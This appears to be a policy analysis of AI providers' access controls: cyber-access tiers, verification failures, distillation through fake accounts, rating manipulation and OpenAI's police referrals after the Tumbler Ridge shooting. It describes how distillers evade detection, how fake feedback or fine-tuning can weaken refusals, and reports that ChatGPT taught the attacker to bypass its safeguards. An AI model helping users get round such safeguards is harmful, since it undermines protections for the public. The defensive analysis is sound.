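| Authorised penetration tests and exploit development | Daybreak Red, for organisations | Red Team Access, for organisations, up to 75 users |
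| The most restricted access | GPT-6 Cyber, with separate approval on top of Red | Specialized Access for testing systems such as power grids, up to 25 users |

An independent bug hunter with a paid Claude plan can now apply to use a Mythos model, six months after Anthropic limited the first one to a few dozen institutions. Anthropic can allow this because a user's access tier determines what the model will help with. Anthropic forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.

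The higher tiers require proof of the applicant's work as well as their identity. A penetration testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm without either can qualify by showing that it has been registered for at least a year, advertises testing services and employs two certified testers, and by providing a redacted report or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence that it can check in a public registry, which a fraudster would find harder to produce in bulk than passports.

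In an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic lists the risk that someone could compel an applicant to hand over access, and promises more caution with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Anthropic and the US government together review each new organisation for Specialized Access, but members of Project Glasswing move into this tier without new approval for current models.

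Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days and for Red Team Access within two weeks, though demand has slowed Red Team reviews. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Applicants who qualify only for a lower tier can use it while Anthropic considers the rest of their application.

### Outsiders who reached Mythos Preview

On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that members of a private Discord channel had been using Mythos Preview without permission. The members gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web. Fortune (2026) reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access and guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The members said they got in on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced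 Project Glasswing.

The live demonstration is good evidence that the group had access to the model. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems, and said it had no evidence that the access had spread beyond those systems. Bloomberg also reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks, but outsiders cannot check this.

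The group got in through a supplier, so stricter vetting of Anthropic's customers would not have prevented this. Each organisation with access to a model adds employees and contractors who might let someone else in. Anthropic's current rules for Red Team Access reduce this risk among customers by limiting the number of users, requiring background checks and requiring users to work on devices that their organisation controls.

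### Researchers who fail verification

Verification can also reject the people it is meant to help. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher at a large company described being refused access for personal research. Persona, the outside firm that checks identity documents, had accepted the researcher's, but OpenAI's page then showed a message that the identity could not be verified or the account was ineligible. Anthropic's programme had accepted the researcher immediately.

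The researcher followed the instructions on the page and retried four or five times. A staff member replied that the programme did not allow retries or appeals, and that support could not override or explain the result. The researcher suspected a bug, possibly because they had first applied through the form for organisations by mistake. A colleague on the same team had succeeded after several attempts on different devices.

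This is one person's report, and OpenAI may have had a reason that it did not share. But the report does show that passing the document check is not enough, because OpenAI makes a separate decision about the account. OpenAI now lets some applicants try again, but its support staff still cannot override a decision or explain the checks behind it. Secrecy makes it harder for impostors to learn how to pass, but it also keeps honest applicants from knowing whether to send a clearer document, fix the account or give up.

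OpenAI admitted to a technical problem in its verification process. After correcting it, the company removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue members, apologised and invited them to reapply, but did not guarantee that they would get their access back.

### Identity checks on ordinary Claude accounts

Anthropic also checks the identity of some users who have not applied for special access. It too uses Persona for ID and selfie checks. It accepts only original government documents, such as a passport, driving licence or national identity card, and rejects photocopies, digital IDs, student cards and temporary paper documents.

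Persona stores the documents and selfies. Anthropic can view them on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but says it does not copy the images to its own systems or train its models on them. Anthropic's contract lets Persona use the data to verify users and to improve its fraud prevention. Anthropic sets the deletion deadlines and may have to disclose data if it receives a valid legal demand. Users get several attempts to pass the check, and those who still fail can contact Anthropic through a form.

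In October 2026, Russian passport holders complained that Anthropic had suspended their accounts after they completed an identity check. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) summarises the complaints, which the news site Meduza had collected. A Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa reported losing access immediately after submitting a passport, two days after paying for a subscription. Users with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia reported similar experiences.

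Anthropic's published grounds for bans include creating an account from an unsupported location, but not Russian citizenship. Anthropic has not publicly addressed these complaints or confirmed that nationality played any part. According to a message one user shared, supposedly from Anthropic, automated systems had detected many signs of policy violations and staff had reviewed them. Nobody has independently confirmed that the message is genuine.

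The timing suggests that nationality may be the reason for the suspensions. But Anthropic may also ask for identification because an account already looks suspicious, for instance because someone opened it in Russia or connected through a service that hides the user's location. The same evidence could then lead to a suspension whatever passport the user submits. Anthropic has not published how often users of other nationalities lose their accounts after the same check, which is needed to tell the two explanations apart.

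### Distillation through fake accounts

Distillation is hard for account controls to detect, because a company can copy a model's abilities with thousands of requests that each look harmless. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

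| Company | Exchanges | Abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding censored topics |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use |

The total averages just under 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. A per-account usage limit low enough to stop a campaign like this would therefore inconvenience many honest customers.

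Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services that resell it. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it, so banning accounts has little effect when a provider cannot link them.

Identity checks make new accounts more expensive but do not stop the trade in them. Lawfare describes intermediaries who supply foreign phone numbers, payment services and fake IDs. If a fake ID fails, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit real people to verify their own identities for accounts they will never use.

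Looser access for trusted groups can also attract impostors. Anthropic reported that fraudsters most often exploited its educational accounts, security research programmes and startup programmes, and it has strengthened verification for all three. This fraud may help explain why it now requires red teams to show proof of past work.

In February OpenAI and Google also said they had been victims of distillation, and Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. In April the White House accused foreign groups, mostly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argued that the copied abilities might not last as detection improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

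In September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint advisory on distillation. The agencies allege that these companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of how they develop AI. They also allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. If this is true, Moonshot got that data even though Fable 5 had a classifier for distillation from the day it was released.

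### Signals that link accounts

A provider can detect distillation by comparing accounts. Anthropic noticed DeepSeek accounts that sent similar traffic at coordinated times and shared payment methods. It also looks for variations of one prompt that arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts and target the same narrow skill. Some prompts asked Claude to write out its reasoning step by step, which produces good training material for another model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

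The three agencies suggest watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, subscriptions with unusually heavy use for their price, and traffic on the scale of a large business. Each signal is weak by itself. For example, a service might have 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent. If half of the fraudulent accounts and 1% of the honest ones used their full allowance immediately, that signal would flag 12,000 fraudulent accounts and almost 100,000 honest ones.

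Suppose that half of the fraudulent accounts also share a payment method with many others, compared with 0.1% of honest accounts. If the two signals are independent, flagging only accounts that show both would catch about 6,000 fraudulent accounts and 100 honest ones. The signals won't be fully independent, because if a company signs up 500 employees on one card and puts them straight to work, their accounts would show both. So a provider should review the requests from a group of accounts before banning them all.

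Campaigns have adapted to this kind of detection. According to CyberInsider's summary of the advisory, the companies allegedly spread their requests over several cloud providers and resellers, removed identifying information from the requests, and switched routes automatically when a provider blocked one. Because no single provider sees the whole pattern, Anthropic and the agencies want AI companies and cloud services to share what they find.

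The agencies also recommend that providers "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful for training. This amounts to the hidden degradation that Anthropic abandoned for AI development requests two days after launching Fable 5. The agencies say distillers already run quality checks to detect altered answers, which further weakens the tactic. An honest customer flagged by mistake probably runs no such checks and could be misled.

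### What is disputed about distillation

Everyone involved accepts that distillation can be legitimate. Anthropic notes that AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, and the US agencies call it a useful research technique. Fortune (2026) described the February accusation as part of a dispute over where standard industry practice begins. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July.

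That reply is reasonable about the technique but does not address how the companies got access. They broke Anthropic's terms by using false identities and evading regional restrictions, whatever they did with the answers. It is a separate question whether a customer who paid for a service honestly would be wrong to train on its answers, and AI companies have an obvious commercial interest in that question.

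It is also unclear how much the copying helped. One American official told Reuters that the US government saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The number of exchanges is not a reliable measure of this, because some of the traffic may have been ordinary work. The agencies themselves report that MiniMax used Claude Code for its internal programming.

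Attribution relies largely on evidence that only the providers and governments can see. Anthropic says it matched request data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and traced DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, and that other companies confirmed some of its findings. Such evidence is more persuasive than a suspicious volume of requests alone.

Some dates in the government's advisory are also inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after the first version of R1. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, but in that case the agencies have the period wrong. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download, so Moonshot needed no fake account to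 use it. These errors are a reason to be careful with the advisory's details, though they do not refute its main accusation.

Even successful detection usually comes late. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic could stop further extraction but could not take back the answers MiniMax already had.

### Changing a model through feedback or fine-tuning

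Distillation doesn't change the original model, but users could change it if its provider trains on their conversations or their ratings of its answers. Someone with many accounts might, for example, approve every answer that praises a certain company. On a popular subject, honest ratings would outnumber the fake ones. But if only 200 people rate answers about that company in a month, 300 fake accounts would cast 60% of the ratings.

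Providers can limit how much any account contributes, discard ratings from linked or very new accounts, and review samples of ratings before using them. Ratings have no effect until providers train and release a new version, so providers have time to catch mistakes and can compare the new version with the old one before release.

Fine-tuning on a hosted service is a more direct way to remove a model's trained refusals, but it normally changes only the customer's own version. To prevent this, providers can screen the training examples, test the finished model with harmful requests and keep the usual classifiers running around it. The later checks matter more than the screening, because training on harmless-looking text can also weaken refusals.

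### The limit set by open-weight models

None of these controls apply to a model that people can download, because there is no account to verify or ban. One alternative is to make the model less capable of harm before releasing it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. This reduced its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

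Removing the material therefore made the new model's improvement about a sixth smaller than it would otherwise have been, but the model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. Moonshot made the weights public on 4 November. By early December the model led the open-weight models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Skilled users may also be able to train some of the missing ability back in, as GovAI warned about biological models.

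Removing training material also affects everyone equally. OpenAI and Anthropic can give a hospital's security team more help than an anonymous user, whereas everyone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro, defender or criminal, gets the same reduced skills. A criminal whom Daybreak rejects can still download Kimi. The strict rules around GPT-6 Cyber and the Mythos models therefore prevent only the harm that people could not do with the best downloadable model, so they prevent less with each stronger open-weight release.

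## Warnings, bans and police reports in cases of violence

Most of the controls described so far withhold something that a person needs to misuse the service, such as working exploit code or a stronger model. But a person who wants to attack a school may not need anything from a chatbot. Refusing to answer or closing the account may leave that person just as dangerous, so the provider also has to decide whether to tell someone, such as the police or a parent.

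### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada. She then killed five children and a staff member at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

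O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. An automated system had flagged the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a referral. The newspaper The Republic describes the standard as an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. It also reports that OpenAI staff contacted Canadian police after learning of the shooting.

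CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed its staff had considered going to the police. The Wall Street Journal reported that the user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and that about a dozen employees debated what to do. British Columbia, which sued OpenAI in California in September, alleges that the safety team recommended contacting the police and that the company's leaders overruled it. O'Leary mentions no such disagreement.

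Outsiders can't settle this without the full conversations. The province's attorney general said OpenAI refused to share them with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). An American journalist has published some of them. According to Vennavally-Rao (2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*), he found that ChatGPT had taught the attacker how to get around its safeguards. If that is right, the model's own safeguards failed as well.

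The ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT either. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but the company found her second account only after her name became public, and then shared it with the police. O'Leary does not say when the attacker opened the account or what she used it for.

### Whether a report would have prevented the attack

Nobody can tell from this one case whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. To prevent it, the police would have had to take the report seriously, have legal grounds to act, and do something that still made a difference in February. US prosecutors have charged a man with conspiring with the attacker, and allege that the two discussed preparations on the messaging service Discord from November 2025. If the plan took shape only then, OpenAI's reviewers could not have found it in June, and a police visit that summer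 might have found little.

The police already knew the attacker from several calls about her mental health, most recently in spring 2025, so one more warning might have changed nothing. But they had seized guns from the home and later returned them at the owner's request, which a relative said happened about a month before the attack. A report from OpenAI might have affected that decision. It is unclear how much this would have helped. The police said in February that they had never seized the main gun used at the school, while a court filing in November claims that they had returned a gun later used in the attack.

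Even a small chance of saving eight lives would have justified a phone call, but the reviewers did not know that the user would kill anyone. They needed a rule they could apply to everyone who writes about gun violence. This case became famous because of how it ended, so to judge the rule, outsiders would need to know how many other banned users had seemed equally dangerous and what those people went on to do.

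The case is better evidence about the limits of bans than about the limits of detection, since OpenAI's software found the account and people read the messages. After OpenAI closed the account, it could no longer see what the user would have written there, and it missed her second account. A ban without a report to the police can therefore leave a provider knowing less about someone it was worried about.

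### Looser criteria for telling the police

O'Leary says that OpenAI had started revising its referral criteria with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts "several months" before her letter. The new criteria allow for the possibility that someone is about to commit violence without having discussed the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. She says that under these criteria OpenAI would report the account it banned in June 2025.

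OpenAI had probably begun to loosen its criteria before the attack, which took place only 16 days before the letter. If so, it could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had recently banned for violence, and might have found this one. O'Leary does not say whether OpenAI rechecked any old cases. A recheck would take far less work than reading new conversations, and intrude less on privacy because reviewers had already seen the messages.

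OpenAI also promised to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police, get better at detecting banned users who return, and periodically reassess the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to the German broadcaster DW.

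In its April statement on community safety, OpenAI gave "imminent and credible risk" as its standard for reporting conversations to the police. The wording is almost the same as in 2025, but reviewers now need less evidence to decide that a conversation meets it, so the published standard is a poor guide to which conversations OpenAI will report.

Under American law, providers may disclose a user's messages if they reasonably believe someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury, but they have no clear duty to do so (de Mello Barreto, 2025, *Balancing Safety and Privacy*).

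### Notices to parents

Since autumn 2025, OpenAI has let parents link their accounts to their teenagers'. Parents can't read the conversations, but OpenAI may notify them if its software and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress. In July 2026, it began telling linked parents when it bans a teenager for breaking its rules on violence (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI Will Start Notifying Parents If Their Teen Has Been Kicked Off*).

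A parent can lock away a gun or arrange treatment without involving the police. The Tumbler Ridge attacker was 17 when OpenAI banned her, so a notice like this might have reached a parent if the feature had existed and the accounts had been linked. But a teenager with something to hide can use an account their parents don't know about. A notice can also go to a parent who already knows about the problem or contributes to it.

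OpenAI has no equivalent notice for adults who threaten others. In April it said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact, whom it could notify when the user might need support. The feature only helps if the user names someone in advance, and people planning an attack have little reason to do that.

### Ending chats and pausing accounts

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced several measures that apply before a user has done enough to justify a ban or a police report. It said they would start to roll out within weeks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describe the plan:

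| Situation | Adults | Users OpenAI believes are under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about past mass attacks | Less detail, whatever the reason for asking | The same |
| Recent chats with warning signs of violence | More cautious answers about anything the user could misuse | The same; OpenAI is working to apply these limits even without warning signs |
| Practical questions about weapons or security systems | No new general limit | Less information, even without warning signs |
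| A chat in which the user fixates on violence | ChatGPT can end the chat | The same |
| Several chats ended for this reason | OpenAI may temporarily pause the account | The same; OpenAI is working on notices to parents |

OpenAI can apply the limit on past attacks without judging the user. ChatGPT will no longer piece together how an attacker obtained weapons and carried out an attack, or compare in detail how much harm different attacks caused. People can still ask how an attack affected its victims and how to recognise warning signs. Historians, journalists and teachers get less help, even when their purpose is obvious. The benefit is probably modest, because the limit covers information already available elsewhere online, but it may still prevent ChatGPT from collecting that information for someone who admires the attackers.

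Whether the model answers more cautiously depends on what the user wrote earlier. Two people could ask the same question about a hunting rifle and get different answers because one of them had made a dark joke the day before. That person may have no way to know that the joke was the reason. OpenAI has not defined what it counts as a warning sign, and says it is still working on how to recognise these signs reliably.

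When Claude ends a chat, the user can start another. ChatGPT's version is a stronger control because repeated endings can lead to a pause in access. A pause harms an innocent user less than a ban and gives an angry person time to calm down. If the user returns, OpenAI can see whether the conversations continue in the same way.

A disadvantage of ending a chat is that ChatGPT can no longer calm the user down. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to de-escalate when users are in distress and to direct them to local services, which may help someone with violent thoughts more than ending the chat. OpenAI says it is working with mental health and violence prevention experts on these measures. It has published no figures on ended chats or paused accounts, so it is too early to say whether they help.

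### Predicting a user's age

The stricter limits for teenagers apply only if a user gives an age between 13 and 17 or OpenAI's software estimates that the user is under 18. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, these users automatically get a version with stronger protections. The software bases its estimate on signals such as behaviour. OpenAI has since strengthened the software so that it keeps checking new signals and can change the user's version later.

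The software may mistakenly put an adult in the teen version or a teenager in the adult version. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI gave no figure for the first error in its October announcement. The second is harder to measure, because a teenager who gets the adult version has little reason to complain.

Suppose that 10 million of a service's 100 million users are under 18. If the software correctly identifies 90% of them and wrongly places 5% of adults in the teen version, that version will contain 9 million teenagers and 4.5 million adults. A third of its users would be adults placed there by mistake, and 1 million teenagers would still have the adult version.

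Adults in the teen version can prove their age through Persona, the outside firm that also checks identities for OpenAI's trusted access programme. Those who don't want to give Persona their personal information have to accept the tighter limits. The limits may hardly matter to an adult who wants help with homework, but they matter more to a locksmith or a crime novelist, who may need the information about security systems or weapons that OpenAI withholds from teenagers.

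Age-based limits also stop applying when a user turns 18. The Tumbler Ridge attacker did so in August 2025, before the alleged planning on Discord began, so an accurate age predictor would have given her the adult version throughout the months of alleged planning.

### More than 200 police referrals

OpenAI said in its October announcement that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or slightly more than two a day. If ChatGPT had 500 million users, that would be about one referral per 2.5 million users. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI gave no breakdown by country, type of threat or outcome, and no figure for an earlier quarter. Without an earlier figure, readers can't tell whether the looser criteria increased the number of reports.

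OpenAI sends about 300 times as many child-safety reports as reports about violence, judging by its total for the first half of the year. One reason is that the law requires American providers to report any child sexual abuse material they find. Another is that an illegal image is itself evidence of a crime, whereas judging a violent conversation usually means predicting what the user will do.

OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and cites two news reports. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other is about a farmer in Brazil who allegedly told ChatGPT, in chats spread over two months, that he planned to kill his son, aged eight, and to attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody, and had to wear an electronic bracelet and stay away from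 his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

The referral may have saved a child's life. If the accusation is wrong, the referral put an innocent man in custody for almost two months and cut him off from his son. The case can't be one of the 200, because 54 days before 13 August was 20 June, before the quarter began.

The lawyer also says that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the investigators were missing evidence that could help either side. The user might have written a violent sentence to continue a story that ChatGPT had started, or he might have repeated it after ChatGPT urged him to get help. Police should get both halves of a conversation for the same reason that an exchange classifier reads the request and the answer together.

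The outcomes of referrals matter more than their number. Suppose that one in every 100 people OpenAI reports would otherwise attack someone, and that the police prevent a quarter of those attacks. Out of 400 reports, they would prevent one attack, fail to prevent three, and investigate 396 people who would never have attacked anyone. Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens to the 396. Saving a life would justify having a trained officer talk briefly with each of them, but jailing hundreds of people for weeks would be hard to defend.

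OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. OpenAI says the reports will include anonymised examples and relevant data, but it has not committed to publishing the outcomes of referrals or the errors in its age predictions.

### The dispute over private conversations

The argument for acting earlier is that a provider may learn of a user's violent thoughts before anyone else does. If it waits until an attack is imminent, the police may have only hours to respond, and the user may already have moved to another service. Earlier, a warning or a call from a parent might be enough.

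The main argument against wider monitoring is that people tell chatbots things they tell nobody else. De Mello Barreto compares AI providers with banks, which American law requires to keep records and report certain transactions. The Supreme Court upheld those rules in 1974, partly because they covered specific kinds of transaction and gave the government no direct access to the records without legal process. Because conversations with a chatbot can also reveal intimate thoughts and relationships, he thinks courts might demand stronger protections for them and might reject a law that required blanket monitoring.

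He would limit any legal duty to monitor to the gravest threats, by which he mainly means biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Software would look only for signs of these dangers chosen in advance. The law could also:

- forbid companies to hand over unflagged conversations in bulk
- require them to delete the collected data after a fixed time unless a warrant preserves it
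- stop the police from using it to pursue lesser offences
- let people sue if someone improperly accesses or shares their data

This duty would probably not cover a school shooter, since one person with a gun threatens far fewer people than an engineered virus. After Tumbler Ridge, that is the hardest consequence of the proposal to accept. However, the proposal would not have prevented OpenAI from reporting the attacker, because companies could still monitor voluntarily and warn the police in an emergency. The disagreement is therefore about whether the law should force every provider to look for signs of ordinary violence.

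If companies are required only to report what they find, they may look less. De Mello Barreto notes that they could move models onto users' own devices or use encryption that prevents them from reading conversations. Companies left to decide everything themselves, without clear legal limits, may give the authorities more than they need to, and the risk of lawsuits over one missed attacker gives them a reason to report too many people.

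Monitoring may also discourage people from asking for help. People frightened by their own violent thoughts might stop talking about them if they expect a visit from the police, and some would then miss advice to see a doctor or call a helpline. This effect is difficult to measure because providers have no record of conversations that never happen, but the risk grows as providers report weaker signs of danger.

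OpenAI says it reports few people to the police and involves trained staff before it does. It tells only the user about most bans for violence, and only a small share of cases reach the deeper investigation that can lead to a referral. Reviewers have limited access to user information and work under confidentiality rules, while mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI also does not share teenagers' conversations with their parents, and says it gives parents only the information they need to support their child's safety.

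These are sensible precautions against mistaken reports, but they only partly answer the objection about privacy. Software still scans the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong, and a person may read some of them. More careful review can further reduce the privacy of everyone OpenAI flags, because a reviewer often needs to read the surrounding messages to tell fiction from a threat.

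The strongest argument for limiting intrusion is that each response should be proportionate to the evidence. A more cautious answer affects only one conversation and can follow a weak signal, while a pause in access should require a pattern of signals. A police report can change the rest of someone's life, so a human reviewer should first read the whole exchange and find a serious risk to others. The user need not have given a date or named a target, since the Tumbler Ridge attacker apparently gave OpenAI neither.
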